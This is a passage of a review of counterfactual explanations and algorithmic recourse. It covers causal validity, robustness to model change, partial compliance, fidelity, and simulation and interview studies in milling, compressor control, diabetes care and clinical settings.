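According to one of their theorems, if an action changes only causes of the outcome, the average score afterwards equals the share of similar people who improve, so recommendations that go further past the model's boundary should succeed more often. The theorem assumes an optimal model, no hidden common causes, and new values similar to those in the training data. In a simulation where every feature was a cause, causal recourse with a target score of 0.5 led to improvement for only about half of the people. DiCE's prediction loss drops to zero at a probability of about 0.73. Even if the score is calibrated, about 27 per cent of settings at that point would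 fail, whereas under the invented costs in the previous section, any setting with a failure probability above 7.9 per cent should be discarded. A developer can raise the target score without involving a reviewer, but the recommended changes become larger.

The same theorem gives a minimum acceptance rate. Let γ now be the average score after the action, t the score needed for approval, and η the share of people approved. Approved people score at most 1 and refused people at most t, so γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

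η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the model approves at least 90 per cent of those who follow the advice.

These results assume correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues concede is rarely available in practice. An engineer can supply some of it. Any engineer would see that "move the sensor" is absurd, but a generator returns "vibration 3.9", which looks reasonable and leaves the operator to work out how to reach it. An engineer who knows that vibration is a symptom can exclude it from the search once, before release, so reviewing each recommendation adds little protection against this failure. If nobody knows which features are causes, somebody has to change a feature and see whether the defects stop, because reading the recommendations won't show which ones are.

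### When another model rejects the advice

Several models can fit the same data about equally well yet disagree about individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) generated counterfactuals for one credit model and tested them on other models with similar error rates. Two of their generators looked for small changes, and a third kept to combinations of values that resemble real applicants. The third generator's counterfactuals worked on the other models more often in almost every comparison.

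The small-change advice often left an applicant's record of late payments unchanged, although people whom the model correctly approved usually paid on time. A different model may give that record more weight and reject the applicant. Advice that resembles real, approved applicants is safer but requires larger changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that these changes are at most twice as large if the generator has a perfect model of the data, and they expect a larger difference in practice.

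For Alice, the mortgage applicant, the second model matters if the bank switches to it before she reapplies. For the milling machine, disagreement between models is a useful warning. Suppose a second model, equally accurate on past data, puts the heat limit at 1,370 rpm and so predicts a failure at 1,350 rpm. A selective-review system can send that setting to the engineer because the models disagree. If both models have learned a limit of 1,340 rpm, they agree, and comparing them gives no warning.

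Retraining produces the same problem over time. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model on one dataset, generated advice from it, and trained the same type of model on a second dataset that was collected later or elsewhere, or corrected for errors. The share of advice that no longer produced a favourable prediction under the new model ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, both logistic regression models were about 95 per cent accurate, but 97 to 98 per cent of the advice failed under the newer one. With a large neural network on the same records, almost all of the advice still worked.

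Retraining also invalidated advice from causal recourse. On German credit data, it invalidated none of the advice with logistic regression and 96 per cent with a random forest. Some of the datasets were small (the student records from Jordan had 129 entries), so the individual percentages are rough. But the accuracy figures do show that a bank can't assume its old advice still holds just because its model is accurate.

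Rawal and colleagues derive a formula for a simple case. Suppose a linear model's boundary moves by a distance δ against the applicants, and the distance by which their advice had overshot the old boundary follows an exponential distribution with rate ρ. The share of advice that becomes invalid is

1 − e^(−ρδ)

The average overshoot is 1/ρ. If the boundary moves by a tenth of that distance, about 10 per cent of the advice fails, and if it moves by the full distance, 63 per cent does. Generators are designed to keep changes small, which also keeps the overshoot small and makes the advice more likely to fail when the boundary moves.

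A loan officer can't tell from the advice when it will stop working, but one who knows that the bank plans a new lending policy can warn Alice. The bank can also promise, without needing a reviewer, to honour its advice until a stated date. But if following the advice changes only a symptom of creditworthiness, the bank has promised to lend to people who may not repay. König and colleagues call such a guarantee a binding commitment to misclassification. In their experiments, replacing the model with another of similar accuracy barely affected improvement-focused advice, but other models were unlikely to accept applicants who followed the gaming advice, which changed only symptoms.

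### Advice that survives a change of model

A generator can also prepare for retraining in advance. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, search for the recommendation that does best against the worst plausible change to the model. Their method, ROAR, solves

min over x″ of max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1) + λ · c(x, x″)

The model's weights are w, δ is a change to them, and Δ is the set of changes considered plausible. The loss ℓ is small when the changed model gives the wanted prediction, and c is the cost of moving from x to x″. The algorithm finds the change δ that most increases the loss for the current candidate, adjusts the candidate to lower the combined loss and cost, and repeats both steps until that total settles.

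In Karimi and colleagues' loan example, suppose retraining might lower the weight on the bank balance from 5 to 4.5. An applicant who has saved up to the recommended $30,000 would then score 75,000 + 4.5 × 30,000, or $210,000, which is too low for the bank to approve her. To be approved under either weight, she needs a balance of $33,333. She then has to save $8,333 instead of $5,000, two-thirds more, and the extra saving is unnecessary if the weight stays at 5.

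Upadhyay and colleagues say their advice is "substantially more robust (67 - 100%)" than that of earlier methods and does not require substantially larger changes to the input. They also prove an upper limit on the extra change required, but it is too high to be reassuring. At 95 per cent confidence, one term of the limit alone is about 1.2 times the greatest distance between any two possible inputs.

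Later work disputes that robustness adds little burden with this method. The problem is non-convex, so a step-by-step search can settle on a poor answer, and ROAR can't guarantee the best one. In *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025) offer an exact method for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression. They observe that the most damaging change within the allowed limit alters only one weight, by the full amount. With d features, this leaves 2d possible changes, since each weight can go up or down. The algorithm solves one convex problem for each and keeps the least burdensome answer.

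The theorem is stated for every finite p, which sets how the method measures the size of a model change. The proof sketch works for p = 1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, but not for p = 2, which limits the square root of the sum of squares. For example, if p = 2, the limit is 1 and two features both have the value 1, changing one weight can lower the score by 1, but changing both by about 0.71 lowers it by about 1.41. The most damaging change therefore no longer involves only one weight. The comparison with ROAR for logistic regression uses p = 1 and isn't affected.

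In that comparison, Kyaw and colleagues measured the "price" of advice, which is the loss under the worst model change plus the weighted cost to the applicant. ROAR's price was 21 to 100 per cent higher than the exact method's on German credit data, and between 63 per cent higher and 26 times as high on small-business loans. Much of the apparent price of robustness therefore came from the search method. The rest came from robustness itself, since the exact method's price on the German data rose by 25 to 43 per cent when Kyaw and colleagues allowed for a model change five times as large.

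Advice with an optimal price can still become invalid, because the method may accept some risk of rejection to save the applicant effort. The result also depends on Δ, which somebody has to choose without knowing how the bank will retrain. Kyaw and colleagues mention work by Turbal and colleagues that instead protects advice against models of similar accuracy. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, study advice given before the model has all of an applicant's information. They offer guarantees that this advice will be valid and calculate how much calibration data the guarantees require.

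All of these guarantees concern the prediction. They still help a machine operator somewhat, because a setting that survives small changes to the model lies further from the model's boundary and so tolerates small errors in the model. A robust generator might return 59 Nm at 1,400 rpm instead of 61, which leaves room for the motor to speed up. It would still return 1,350 rpm on a hot day unless the set of plausible changes included a model with the heat limit at 1,380.

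### Carrying out only part of the advice

People don't always make every change a counterfactual recommends. An applicant may be able to pay off only two of four credit cards, or may mistake a list of required changes for a list of options. Zhou (2023), in *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied applicants who follow part of the advice, reapply, and repeat this with new advice each time they are refused.

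Zhou proves that this never increases the total change an applicant must make if the generator always finds the nearest counterfactual, for common distance measures that add up the changes in each feature. The same target stays nearest after each partial step, so no effort is wasted. The applicant may be approved before reaching the target if it lies well inside the approved region.

Most generators don't guarantee the nearest counterfactual, so an applicant who follows their recommendations can end up back where they started. In Zhou's example, a person with $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt receives a target of $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. When the person is halfway there, at $30,000 and $3,000, a new search returns a different target of $10,000 and $1,000. Halfway to that target, the person is back at $20,000 and $2,000.

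Choosing at random among several targets also wastes effort. In a simulation with five possible targets, people who completed half of each recommendation spent about ten times as much total effort as people who completed the first one in full. In tests with the DiCE library on two real datasets, partial steps raised the total effort by up to 80 per cent under some configurations on census data, but small steps often lowered it on German credit data.

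Following only half of a counterfactual's advice can be worse than following none of it when the advice concerns a machine or a drug, whereas a loan applicant who stops halfway mainly loses time and money. For example, a machine at 1,400 rpm and 65 Nm that is moved halfway to the recommended 1,350 rpm and 62 Nm runs at 1,375 rpm and 63.5 Nm. Its power is still too high, at about 9,143 W, and if the temperature gap is 8.4 K, the lower speed also causes a heat failure. A counterfactual might also combine more insulin with a larger meal, and a patient who takes the insulin but skips the meal risks dangerously low blood sugar.

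An expert can often spot this danger by asking what happens if the person makes only some of the changes. A clinician would know that the insulin is unsafe without the meal. But the expert also has to check combinations that the generator never recommended, and a reviewer who only approves or rejects the complete recommendation may not think of them. On the factory floor, a controller that applies all the values itself avoids partial compliance, which slightly favours automation.

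### What fidelity can and cannot guarantee

A counterfactual is faithful to the prediction model if software has checked it on that model. Advice that comes from the model only indirectly can lose this fidelity.

One such stand-in is a local linear approximation. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, creates many variations of the case in question and runs the model on each. It gives the variations closest to the original the most weight and fits a simple linear formula g to the model's outputs f by minimising

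Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is a variation, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. The result describes the model near the original case and may be badly wrong further away. Rawal and colleagues used LIME to apply a method designed for linear models to other models. ROAR and Kyaw and colleagues' algorithm also work on a linear approximation when the model isn't linear, and in that case Kyaw and colleagues' proof of optimality no longer applies.

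Suppose all the variations for the milling machine lie close to 1,400 rpm and 65 Nm, where the only problem is excess power. Lowering either speed or torque reduces power, so the linear formula treats every reduction as an improvement. The temperature gap is again 8.4 K.

| Setting | Linear approximation | Prediction model (heat limit learned as 1,340 rpm) | Machine (true limit 1,380 rpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
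| 1,300 rpm, 65 Nm | Healthy | Failure | Heat failure |
| 1,350 rpm, 62 Nm | Healthy | Healthy | Heat failure |
| 1,400 rpm, 61 Nm | Healthy | Healthy | Works, if the speed holds |

Running the prediction model exposes the mistake at 1,300 rpm but not the one at 1,350 rpm, where the model itself is wrong.

In general, a setting that looks healthy in the approximation can fail on the machine only if the approximation is wrong about the model or the model is wrong about the machine. The failure rate is therefore at most the share of settings that pass in the approximation but fail in the model, plus the share that pass in the model but that the machine can't run. Making the approximation more faithful to the model reduces only the first share. Once software checks every recommendation on the model, the first share is zero, and all remaining failures come from errors in the model.

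A language model can also introduce errors when it puts the advice into plain words. If the advice is 1,400 rpm and 61 Nm, a plausible paraphrase is "Lower the torque slightly, to around 61 or 62 Nm", but at 62 Nm the power is about 9,090 W and the process fails. A paraphrase can also turn "do both" into "try either", which produces the partial compliance that Zhou studied. Software can guard against altered numbers by comparing every value in the text with the original, or by showing the original next to it. Experiments are needed to find out how people respond to such texts.

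People can also manipulate explanations, for instance by training a model so that its counterfactuals hide discrimination, as research cited by Zhou shows.

A faithful explanation helps a reviewer find out what the model has learned. If it shows that the model has learned a heat limit of 1,340 rpm, an engineer who knows the true limit can correct the model for every future recommendation. But an engineer who doesn't know the limit may be convinced by the explanation because it is clear and describes the model accurately. That engineer would do better to check the record of past runs near 1,350 rpm at a similar temperature gap or, if there are none, to run a trial on scrap material.

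## Simulation tests of recommended settings

Measuring the failure rate of recommended settings requires applying them and counting how many fail. Researchers have mostly done this in simulation, where a bad setting harms nobody. They judge success by standards ranging from exact failure rules to the predictions of the same model that recommended the settings.

### Milling settings and known failure rules

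Heistracher and colleagues tested recommended settings on the AI4I milling data, whose failure rules are known. They trained five types of prediction model on 80 per cent of the data and kept the rest for testing. They then used DiCE to propose new values for each defective sample in the test set, and applied the rules to check whether each proposal would have prevented the failure.

The table shows how often they did. The F1 score combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of failures it finds, and a perfect model scores 1. Overstrain occurs when torque and tool wear together are too high for the product variant.

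| Prediction model | F1 score | Heat failures fixed | Power failures fixed | Overstrain failures fixed | All failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.99 | 94% | 100% | 84% | 93% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.97 | 89% | 91% | 58% | 81% |
| Neural network | 0.96 | 78% | 71% | 47% | 68% |

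The F1 scores differ by at most 0.03, yet the neural network's settings failed 16 times as often as the decision tree's. One likely reason is that about 97 per cent of the samples are healthy. A program that labelled every sample healthy would have a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 score of 0.96, averaged over both classes and weighted by class size. The neural network has the same scores. Heistracher and colleagues don't say how they averaged, so the match may be a coincidence, but the network may have learned very little about failures. Even the decision tree, with an overall recall of 0.99, detected only 73 per cent of overstrain failures. In a plant, the operator would get no recommendation for failures the model missed, and the success rates above don't include that harm.

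The samples are also small. The test set should contain about 58 defects, and the overstrain percentages fit 19 cases. The decision tree's 2 per cent failure rate would then come from a single bad setting. One failure in 58 is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate from below 0.1 to about 9 per cent. With the invented costs used earlier, the best option could be automation, expert review or leaving the machine alone, depending on where in that range the true rate falls.

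The test probably overstates how often the recommended settings would succeed in a real plant. DiCE could change every input, even the product type, so a setting could eliminate overstrain by switching to a different product. Heistracher and colleagues also left out random failures and tool failures, which occur at a random time after 200 to 240 minutes of use, because no formula could confirm that a setting had prevented them. A setting could therefore pass the test even if the tool was about to break.

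The synthetic process may also favour decision trees, because its failures follow sharp thresholds that trees represent easily. Trees may have less of an advantage on a real machine. No operator took part, so the test assumes that somebody sets every value exactly as recommended.

### Whether operators can "plainly trust" the settings

Heistracher and colleagues ask for expert verification, but they also conclude that operators can "plainly trust" the recommendations with LIME's help. But LIME would repeat the model's mistakes, as noted earlier, and the researchers didn't use it on the recommended settings.

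The researchers used the method on 21 samples that a model had misclassified, 15 of them missed failures and six false alarms. They found the features that appeared most often in LIME's explanations, worked out a range of values for each, and tried random values from that range until the prediction changed. In one case, the model had put the probability of failure at only 47 per cent for a sample that was a real failure. When the researchers lowered the process temperature slightly, to just under 311.1 K, the model predicted a failure.

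The procedure makes the answer correct by altering the sample. The model stays the same and would miss the original failure again. Heistracher and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure finds the model's approximate boundary, not the cause of the defect. They also want an expert to check whether the temperature change is valid.

The only reason to trust the settings therefore comes from the failure rules, and it is much stronger for the decision tree than for the neural network. No expert verified any settings in this study, so it measures how often settings fail but not how often an expert would catch the failures. It therefore doesn't support the more charitable reading that operators can trust the settings once an expert has verified them. When the failure rules are available, as they were here, software can apply them to every setting without an engineer's review.

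### Testing each candidate on the process

Without such rules, a plant can try the settings on the process itself before adopting them. *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (Guerrero, González and Rojas, 2025) presents a method that does this for an industrial compressor, but tests it only in simulation.

The compressor pushes air into a large chamber. A controller regulates the pressure there by turning adjustable blades at the air inlet, and four numbers determine how it reacts to a pressure error. The recommended setting is the smallest change to these numbers that makes the controller meet its specifications. After a step change in the target pressure, the pressure must:

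- rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the change within 20 seconds
- settle within 50 seconds
- overshoot by no more than 20 per cent
- end within 0.01 of the target, where the step itself has size 1.

Engineers can't experiment freely on such a machine because interruptions are expensive and an aggressive test could cause surge, in which the airflow reverses and the pressure swings can damage the blades.

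The method starts from the plant's archive of past pressures and control signals. Archives often don't record the controller's settings, so software estimates them from the signals. It then labels each past controller "pass" or "fail" according to the specifications. The single-controller simulations started from 30 of these examples.

Next, the software fits a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that estimates the probability f(θ) that a controller with settings θ will pass. To find a candidate near the current settings θ₀, it tries to minimise

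J(θ) = d(θ, θ₀) + λ · |f(θ) − 0.5| + β · g(θ − θ₀) + l(θ)

The first two terms are a distance and a prediction loss with a growing weight λ, as in Wachter and colleagues' search, but here the loss is smallest at the boundary where passing and failing are equally likely. The third term, with weight β, discourages changing many settings at once, and the last excludes candidates unlike any earlier controller. The search varies only the numbers that operators are allowed to change, within a limited region around the current settings.

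Because f is only an estimate, the software picks the candidate with the greatest expected improvement:

EI(θ) = E[max(J* − J(θ), 0)]

Here J* is the best value so far. A candidate scores well if, given the classifier's uncertainty, it is likely to beat J* by a useful amount.

The plant then runs the candidate in a short closed-loop test, in which the controller keeps regulating the pressure while the target changes by one step. The software records whether the candidate passed, updates the classifier and chooses the next candidate. At the end, it selects the setting near the boundary that is closest to the original.

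Guerrero and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each of three failing controllers. They then did the same for a system of two linked controllers with eight adjustable numbers. All 600 runs ended with settings that passed, after an average of 12 to 18 tests depending on the starting point. The changes were usually small. In one example with two controllers, the settling time fell from about 66 to 21 seconds.

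Testing a setting in simulation gives better evidence than a change in the classifier's prediction, because the setting succeeds only if the simulated pressure meets the specifications. The test therefore exposes any mistake the classifier makes about a candidate. But testing on a real compressor would mean running the failing candidates too, even if only briefly, and the results don't include how many candidates failed.

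The 600 successes also come from only six starting points on one simulated compressor. Guerrero and colleagues modelled it with linear equations that hold near a healthy operating point, far from surge. These equations don't describe the reversal of airflow during surge, so the simulations can't confirm the researchers' claim that the method preserves the safety margin against it. The search also moves toward the boundary between passing and failing, so the chosen controller may pass only narrowly and fail when conditions change.

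The tests replace an engineer's judgement about which settings will meet the specifications, as well as the usual practice of tuning two linked controllers one after the other. Engineers still have to decide what the specifications should be, which numbers may change and by how much. They also have to judge whether it is safe to run a test on a given day and whether the archive still describes the plant, because the method assumes that the equipment hasn't changed.

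Most of these decisions come before the search, so an engineer wouldn't need to approve each candidate. This makes sense when a test takes about a minute and a failed one does little damage.

### Insulin doses and meals

In *GlyTwin*, Arefeen, Khamesian and colleagues (2025) used counterfactuals to recommend how people with type 1 diabetes could avoid high blood sugar after meals. They followed 50 patients with automated insulin pumps for about 26 days each, which gave data on 2,672 meals after cleaning. A neural network predicted with about 83 per cent accuracy whether blood sugar would go above 180 mg/dL after a meal.

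GlyTwin can change the amount of carbohydrate, the insulin dose, the time between dose and meal, and the blood sugar level at the start of the meal, which the patient would lower by waiting. At each step, it calculates how much a small change in each feature would affect the predicted probability of normal blood sugar. It adds weights for the patient's and physician's preferences, then changes the highest-scoring feature by a fixed amount, such as half a unit of insulin. It normally stops when the predicted probability reaches 60 per cent. Arefeen and colleagues describe a patient who could take two more units of insulin, take one more unit and wait until blood sugar falls to 130 mg/dL, or keep the dose the same and wait until it falls to 110 mg/dL.

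They judged the recommendations in three ways:

- A second prediction model, trained on patient data, predicted normal blood sugar in 85.8 per cent of cases.
- A comparison with the seven most similar past meals gave a success rate of 87.3 per cent.
- In LoopInsighT1, a simulator that models how the body absorbs insulin and carbohydrate, 90 per cent of the recommendations kept blood sugar within the target range.

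No patient followed any of the recommendations. The second prediction model is a weak test because it is only about 80 per cent accurate. Even if it made no more errors on recommended meals than on ordinary ones, a measured success rate of 85.8 per cent would be consistent with a true rate from 66 to 100 per cent. It may also make the same errors as the first model because it was trained on similar patient data. The physiological simulator is more independent, since it is based on knowledge of the body that doesn't come from these patients' records.

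The simulator may also detect a danger that the prediction models can't. Those models classify blood sugar only as high or normal, so an excessive insulin dose can look like a success. GlyTwin also doesn't account for insulin still active from earlier doses or the usual limits on a single dose. In the simulator, a recommendation fails if blood sugar leaves the target range in either direction. Arefeen and colleagues don't say how many of the 10 per cent that failed did so because blood sugar fell too low. The difference matters because low blood sugar can become an emergency within hours, while the harm from high blood sugar after meals mostly builds up over years.

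Averages also hide large differences between patients. Among patients aged 40 to 47, the second model predicted success for only 13 of 27 meals, compared with about 99 of 103 in the other age groups. Arefeen and colleagues suggest that this age group varies more physiologically. But the group's mean age was 40, the bottom of the range, and the researchers had set aside only seven people for testing, so all 27 meals may come from one person. A clinic that tracked results by patient could send such a person's recommendations to a clinician and automate the rest.

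For 23 of 130 meals with high blood sugar, GlyTwin recommended taking insulin 5 or 10 minutes later, which looks odd because late doses are a major cause of high blood sugar after meals. Arefeen and colleagues have no firm explanation but suspect that GlyTwin is avoiding overlapping doses. The mealtimes are also uncertain because the researchers had to estimate them, assuming that each meal began 72 minutes before the blood sugar peak. The research behind this figure gives a spread of 23 minutes, which is larger than the recommended delays.

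A clinician could question each of these recommendations, but a rule can prevent them all. A second version of GlyTwin allows only earlier doses. Its success rate was the same with the second prediction model and slightly lower in the simulator, at 86.9 per cent.

Raising GlyTwin's target probability from 60 to 75 per cent increased the success rate, measured with the second prediction model, to 90.4 per cent. That fits the earlier result that recommendations further past the boundary should succeed more often. But a larger change in insulin may also raise the risk of low blood sugar, which this test can't detect.

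DiCE did almost as well as GlyTwin on the same data, scoring 85.2 per cent with the second model and 86.2 per cent in the simulator. Choosing a newer generator would therefore not remove most of the failures.

Arefeen and colleagues plan to have clinicians assess recommendations on recorded data before any patient follows them. A small study under an endocrinologist's supervision would come next, then a controlled trial.

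A related study reports a perfect score, but on an easier test. In *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways*, Mamun, Arefeen and colleagues (2025) predicted high blood sugar after lunch from food, activity and glucose records, using 159 data points from ten adults who worked full-time. They then used DiCE to generate suggested changes, such as eating 5 grams of fibre instead of 1, or walking for 39 minutes before lunch instead of 9.

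The counterfactuals had a validity of 1.000, which Mamun and colleagues take as a sign of strong potential for clinical validity. They also point out that the example advice about fibre and walking agrees with medical research. But validity concerns only the model's own prediction, so the counterfactuals could score 1.000 even if the model were wrong about every patient. The model was 79 per cent accurate in its main test. On people whose data it hadn't trained on, it was 60 to 69 per cent accurate, and the higher figure required two examples from the new person.

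The model had also learned at least one doubtful relationship. An analysis of its predictions suggested that less sugar in a meal could raise the risk of high blood sugar, a result Mamun and colleagues attribute to other factors that accompany sugar. A generator searching this model could therefore recommend more sugar. The researchers leave clinical trials and a simulator test to future work.

### Work assignments and model configurations

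*Leveraging Counterfactuals for Prescriptive Process Analytics*, by Le, Padella and colleagues, uses DiCE to speed up office work. For an unfinished case, such as a loan application, DiCE recommends the next activity and the employee who should do it. The software generates up to 100 combinations, discards any that give an employee an activity they have never done, and picks the one with the shortest predicted total time. In one example, the model predicted that a case would take 30 days, and the software looked for combinations that would reduce this to 27 days or less.

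The method was tested on records from a bank, an IT support department, a loan provider and a university. A live trial wasn't practical, so simulation models built from the records simulated the rest of each case ten times. If the simulation didn't allow a recommended step, the recommendation was dropped and the simulation continued.

The recommendations generally saved more time than a simpler method that picked the best activity and then a random eligible employee. On the university records, they saved more than twice as much in most configurations. But the prediction model was least accurate on these records, with an average error equal to 75 per cent of the mean case duration. The large advantage may therefore be due more to random assignment working badly there than to accurate advice.

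The absolute time saved is less certain. Le and colleagues compared simulated durations with recommendations to actual past durations without them. If the simulator runs cases 10 per cent too fast, useless advice appears to save 10 per cent. The comparison with random assignment is fairer because both sets of durations were simulated. The results are averages, so they don't show how many recommendations made a case slower.

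In computing, researchers can test a recommendation by carrying it out. In *Counterfactual User Guidance for Improving Transparent Hyperparameter Tuning*, Manai, Bobek and colleagues (2026) recommended configurations of settings for training a machine-learning model, such as the number of decision trees and the learning rate. A prediction model estimated the F1 score each configuration would produce. DiCE and another generator, CFNOW, searched for configurations with the desired score, and the researchers then trained the real model five times with each one.

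The results below are averages over ten configurations each.

| Dataset | DiCE: predicted F1 | DiCE: actual F1 | CFNOW: predicted F1 | CFNOW: actual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.718 | 0.721 | 0.636 | 0.715 |
| Bank marketing | 0.670 | 0.864 | 0.574 | 0.386 |
| Breast cancer | 0.661 | 0.895 | 0.497 | 0.000 |
| Phishing websites | 0.640 | 0.940 | 0.494 | 0.932 |

Most configurations did better than predicted, but CFNOW's configurations for the breast cancer data produced useless models, with an F1 score of zero. The predictions were most reliable on the income data, where the prediction model explained 92 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 70 per cent on the other datasets. Even on the income data, the predicted and actual scores of 16 DiCE configurations had a correlation of only 0.51, so the predictions were only a rough guide to which was best.

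Software can screen these configurations without expert review. It trains the model with each one, measures the model's score and discards any configuration that falls short, which takes some computing time.

### Failure rates by type of test

| Test | What decided success | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heistracher and colleagues: milling settings | Known failure rules of a synthetic machine | 2% to 32%, depending on the prediction model |
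| Guerrero and colleagues: compressor tuning | Step tests on a simulated compressor | 0 of 600 runs ended without a passing setting; no rate for individual candidates |
| Arefeen and colleagues: insulin and meals | Second prediction model; similar past meals; physiological simulator | 14%; 13%; 10% |
| Mamun and colleagues: diet and activity | The same prediction model | None; the 0% concerns predictions only |
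| Le and colleagues: work assignments | Simulations built from past records | None; average time savings only |
| Manai and colleagues: model configurations | Training the real model | None per configuration; 2 of 8 averages were below the prediction |

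## What experts and operators say about generated counterfactuals

None of the simulations above included a person who could refuse a setting. In interviews and design studies, researchers have asked people what they want to know before acting on a counterfactual and what makes them distrust one.

### What paper-mill operators check before changing a setting

Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, interviewed and observed ten control-room operators during their shifts at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. The operators run a stage that removes lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together. They try to keep the Kappa value, an indicator of remaining lignin, close to 30. When it drifts, they plot related variables on one chart and look for anything odd in up to eight hours of recent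 data. If that doesn't explain the problem, they look back weeks, months or even a year for a similar situation and see what worked then.

The researchers based a prototype on this habit. A model forecasts the Kappa value, and the display shows the five most similar past situations in which the value fell between 27 and 32. A bar chart next to them shows feature importance, or how much weight the model gives each sensor. Operators can also plot today's readings against those from a past situation.

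These past situations are counterfactuals only in a loose sense. DiCE would look for a small change to today's values, whereas the prototype retrieves a complete past case that may differ from today's in many ways. The plant has run under those conditions, so the combination of values must be possible. But the operators have to work out for themselves which differences mattered and which they can change.

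Five operators from one plant tried the prototype in February 2024. Four said counterfactuals and feature importance together best helped them understand the prediction. Three chose counterfactuals alone for working out what to adjust, and one chose both.

The operators' actions and requests are more informative than these votes. Nearly all of them used the comparison chart heavily, and some were dissatisfied when a past case didn't match the current readings exactly. They wanted more context to judge how similar a past case was. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing when the case happened, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what outside factors were involved. A recommendation of 1,350 rpm and 62 Nm gives none of this context. If the milling operator could see past runs near 1,350 rpm together with the air temperature, they might notice the heat failures that the model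 gets wrong.

The prototype also mislabeled some sensors. The researchers found the error too late to fix it and told the operators to treat the prototype as a mock-up. The study therefore shows what evidence operators look for, but not whether they would have chosen a good setting.

### What operators, process experts and AI developers can check

In *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer (2023) distinguish three kinds of factory user. A machine operator has little time and only needs to spot obvious errors in one process step. A field expert, such as a process engineer, has more time and can also find smaller errors and check what the model has learned against knowledge of the process. An AI expert looks for the cause of a wrong prediction in order to fix the model.

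On the milling machine, the process engineer may know the true heat limit. The AI developer may not know the limit but can find out that the training data contains hardly any runs just below it, which the engineer can't tell from the recommendation. A reviewer in only one of these roles will miss things that someone in the other would notice.

Mendoza and colleagues designed an interface that shows the default settings, the AI's suggestion and the user's own values side by side, each with a predicted result. This helps a user see what would change. But an AI model produces all the predicted results, so a setting that looks good only because of a mistake in that model will look good in the interface too.

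The three roles come from discussions with industrial partners and almost a year of design reviews, but nobody measured which errors each group catches. *XAIProcessLens* (Manca, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) presents a dashboard that lets AI developers generate counterfactuals interactively to see how a model of a chemical reactor confuses one production phase with another. The researchers left user tests for later, so they didn't measure which errors developers catch either.

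### What clinicians ask for

For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from general practice, surgery, oncology and other fields. They showed each clinician a toy example with feature importance scores, a counterfactual and a set of rules.

The clinicians tended to prefer feature importance because they could grasp it at a glance, although some found it too simple to believe. Counterfactuals took longer to understand but showed the effect of a change. This raised a question about causality, because changing a feature may alter the prediction without altering what happens to the patient. Another objection was that a counterfactual describes a different patient, with no clear reason to look at that one among endless others.

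Röber and colleagues point out that mathematical closeness may differ from closeness in real situations. Two patients with similar blood values, for example, may need different treatment because one of them lives alone and can't manage injections. So if a developer explains a counterfactual only by saying that the distance formula picked it, that shouldn't satisfy a clinician.

The clinicians also wanted to see how certain the model was. In about half of the interviews, they brought up the model's background without being asked, including its training data, validation and sample size. A clinic can supply this background once, before release, but it has to supply a certainty score with every recommendation, and the score is useful only if it is calibrated.

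Clinicians consider some information that the model never receives. One mentioned "soft features" such as a patient's wishes and beliefs. Two of eight clinicians worried that AI would increase the distance between them and their patients. Four others weren't concerned because they would still be in charge of the decision, which wouldn't be true under full automation.

One clinician said that a doctor may trust a device and still feel uneasy about answering for a decision that is "not your own thought". But three of eight said that trust comes automatically once a device has been tested, certified and approved, as it does with laboratory equipment. Their view supports validation before release more than review of every recommendation.

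The interviews lasted about 30 minutes. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. No participant had to accept or reject a real treatment recommendation.

In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), all three practitioners who read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) preferred a single counterfactual with the important parts highlighted to several laid over each other. DiCE's diverse sets of counterfactuals may therefore help a loan applicant looking for options but slow down a clinician. For a heart attack, the practitioners expected changes mainly in the leads, or recording channels, that correspond to the affected part of the heart. Changes elsewhere would give them a reason to doubt a counterfactual even if it flipped the prediction.

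### Why a cardiologist doubted MiMICRI's images

Software can also accept a counterfactual that an expert immediately sees is wrong. In *MiMICRI*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts high blood pressure from magnetic resonance images of the heart. Their tool replaces part of the heart in one patient's image, such as the left ventricle's cavity or the muscle around it, with the same part from another patient. If the prediction changes, the new image is a counterfactual.

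The researchers checked a random set of the combined images with a program that automatically labels the parts of the heart. It found the parts where they should be. The researchers then worked with two experts, a paediatric cardiologist and a data scientist who specialises in medical imaging.

The cardiologist found some of the images clinically implausible. The heart muscle encloses the cavity, so changing one without the other produces a heart that can't exist. One image showed a double wall in the right ventricle, but the program still identified the parts because it could only check whether each one was recognisable. The cardiologist also considered whether the parts fitted together.

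The experts still found the approach easier to interpret than many existing methods. The cardiologist said he was worried about how the tool combined the images, not about the underlying idea.

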